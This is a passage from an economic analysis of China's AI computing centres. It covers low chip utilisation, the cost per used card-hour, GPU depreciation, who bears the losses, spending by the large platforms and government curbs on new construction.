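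These mismatches make national totals a poor guide to shortage. Guo cites an estimate that China will need about 2,577 EFLOPS of high-end AI computing in 2026, compared with the 2,185 EFLOPS of all kinds it had in June. By the end of September, official capacity had reached 2,592 EFLOPS, more than the estimated need, but Economic Daily was still reporting a shortage of high-end computing in November.

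### The cost of a used card-hour

Most of a computing centre's costs don't depend on how busy it is. The cost of an hour of work is therefore:

cost per used card-hour = fixed cost per available card-hour ÷ share of hours used + running cost per hour of use

At 36.8 per cent use, each used hour has to cover 2.7 times as much fixed cost as it would at full use. Guancha describes a centre in western China that was built for about 1,000 cards and costs more than 30 million yuan ($4.4 million) a year to operate. It has filled less than half its racks and uses the installed servers less than 30 per cent of the time. If it uses the equivalent of 150 cards non-stop, each used card-hour costs about 23 yuan. If all 1,000 cards were installed and always in use, the same budget would come to 3.4 yuan per card-hour, although a full centre would also pay more for electricity.

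The price of the chip and its resale value matter too. In late 2025 an H200 cost about 250,000 yuan in China as part of a server. The table spreads that price over its working life and leaves out all other costs:

| Assumption | Yuan per used hour at full use | At 60% use | At 36.8% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years, then worthless | 5.7 | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| Two years, then worthless | 14.3 | 23.8 | 38.8 |
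| Five years, then resold at 70% of the original price | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.7 |

Experts cited by Huxiu warn that older chips could lose their commercial value within two years, because Nvidia now releases a new generation every 12 months. But Guo reports that some high-end cards can still sell for 70 per cent of their original price after five years. Guo's figure is more plausible for scarce Nvidia chips, because export controls keep newer ones out of China. A little-known Chinese card with poor software could lose its value much faster.

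High resale values also give owners less reason to find customers. A company that expects its cards to keep most of their value can afford to leave them idle, even though other firms are short of computing power. Hu Rong, who chairs a state-owned data company in Wuhu, has warned that the most dangerous sign is people speculating on GPUs as if they were houses, according to Huxiu.

According to Huxiu, many small western centres lose money because they use less than 70 per cent of their capacity. If 70 per cent is the break-even point and nearly all costs are fixed, a centre at 36.8 per cent would earn 53 fen for every yuan it spends. At 60 per cent it would earn 86 fen and still need a subsidy or higher prices.

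Raising use from 36.8 to 60 per cent would give users 63 per cent more computing from the same cards. In the pool that CAICT counted, this equals adding about 273,000 cards at the old rate of use.

The gain could be that large only if the idle chips suited the waiting work. If half the chips were makes that few customers want and were busy only 20 per cent of the time, the other half would have to run constantly to bring the average up to 60 per cent.

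### Who bears the losses?

Guo divides the market among four types of operator and gives shares for three of them. The share for local state platforms is what remains:

| Operator | Market share | Financial results |
|---|---|---|
| State telecom carriers | 28% | Profitable overall |
| Public cloud companies | 25% | Moving from loss to profit |
| Specialist computing companies | 22% | Large profits at the leaders, losses at many small firms |
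| Local state platforms | About 25% | Much idle capacity, often with long-term losses |

The carriers are best placed to absorb a few empty centres. They have income from their phone and internet businesses and, according to Everlyn and colleagues, own about a third of national data-centre capacity. China Mobile's revenue from AI computing services also grew by 130 per cent in the first half of 2026, and China Telecom's by 95 per cent, but this growth does not show that each new centre makes money.

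Local governments are more exposed. 赛格大道 says that urban investment companies, which already have large debts, bear most of the cost of local computing centres. Guancha says such a company might still build one because the centre counts as an asset on its balance sheet and helps it obtain policy funding and bank credit, whether or not anyone rents the chips.

Banks lose money if these companies can't repay. A lender could seize the cards, but cards nobody wants to rent are poor collateral. As they did for a road builder in Guizhou, banks may prefer to give the borrower more time, which hides the loss for years. Neither 赛格大道 nor Guancha estimates how much banks have lent for computing centres.

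Private companies have already reported losses. Beijing Sinnet, which runs data centres and cloud services, lost 759 million yuan in 2025 on revenue of 7.18 billion, Huxiu reports. It added a record 26,000 racks that year, but customers occupied only about 60 per cent of all its racks. Its data-centre business still had a gross margin of 29 per cent, so empty racks probably don't explain the whole loss.

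Companies that came from other industries look weaker. Pingzhi Information moved from digital reading into servers and announced computing orders worth more than 2.2 billion yuan, but only three of its nine winning bids had led to formal contracts. It expected to lose 130 to 190 million yuan in 2025, partly because it planned to change its depreciation period for equipment. 赛格大道 reports that Nongshang Environment stopped work on a computing project in Guangzhou in early 2026 after running out of cash.

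These cases may not be isolated. Huxiu also cites a review of 99 listed companies linked to computing rental, more than half of which saw their gross margins fall in the third quarter of 2025. Others are doing very well. Paratera, which sells computing services, uses 90 to 95 per cent of its capacity, and its net profit grew by more than 800 per cent in 2025.

The contract largely determines who pays for an idle chip. A company that leases a hall and leaves its servers idle still owes rent and bears the loss, but the landlord bears it if nobody leases the hall. Shareholders will pay for most of the mistakes at firms like Sinnet, while taxpayers could end up paying for those at centres owned by local state companies. Huxiu goes further and concludes that taxpayers will end up paying for the whole bubble.

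### The big platforms keep spending

The largest internet companies are spending far more than before. 赛格大道 puts their planned spending for 2026 at more than 200 billion yuan for Alibaba, at least 180 billion for Tencent and at least 300 billion for ByteDance. The total of at least 680 billion yuan (about $100 billion) equals 85 per cent of the 800 billion yuan a year that the NDRC expects all investors to put into computing networks, although the companies will spend some of it abroad or on other things.

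Tencent's recent spending is strong evidence that good chips are in short supply. Its capital spending grew by only 3 per cent in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, and fell short of its target. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had wanted to buy more cards but for a long time could not get them, 中国证券报 reported. Tencent spent another 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026. To reach 180 billion for the year, it would have to spend about 49 billion in each remaining quarter, and whether it can may again depend on chip supply.

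Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Everlyn and colleagues. For the first time on record, all three had negative free cash flow, meaning they invested more cash than their businesses brought in. A profitable company can do this for years if it has savings or can borrow, but it makes these companies more dependent on future demand for AI. If that demand falls short, their shareholders will bear the loss.

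The platforms already have users waiting for computing, so their main risk is that those users will not keep paying enough to cover the cost of the chips. Local governments face a different risk, because many local centres have yet to find users.

### Curbs on new building

The central government has tried to stop the least promising projects. Huxiu reports that in October 2025 the NDRC said that, in principle, nobody should build new large or very large data centres outside the national hubs. The NDRC also told developers to favour the hubs' designated clusters and encouraged the owners of small, scattered and inefficient facilities to consolidate them.

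Construction has continued. China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use in June 2026 and nearly 400 more under construction or planned, according to 赛格大道. In July, developers began a 5.1-billion-yuan centre in Qingyang, one of the designated clusters. The same month, a state-owned company in Jinan, the capital of Shandong province, was pursuing a local computing network planned to the standard of a 100,000-card cluster. Jinan lies outside the eight hubs, so either the project has an exemption or the wording "in principle" gives local officials considerable discretion.

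The rule also controls where companies build, but it doesn't require them to have customers. Some of the hubs are in the west, which already has about a third of the country's AI computing capacity but only a ninth of the demand. Economic Daily proposes requiring the backers of a new centre to have a list of intended uses and signed agreements with customers to get approval. It also proposes that governments subsidise users instead of builders, so that public money doesn't go to centres nobody wants.
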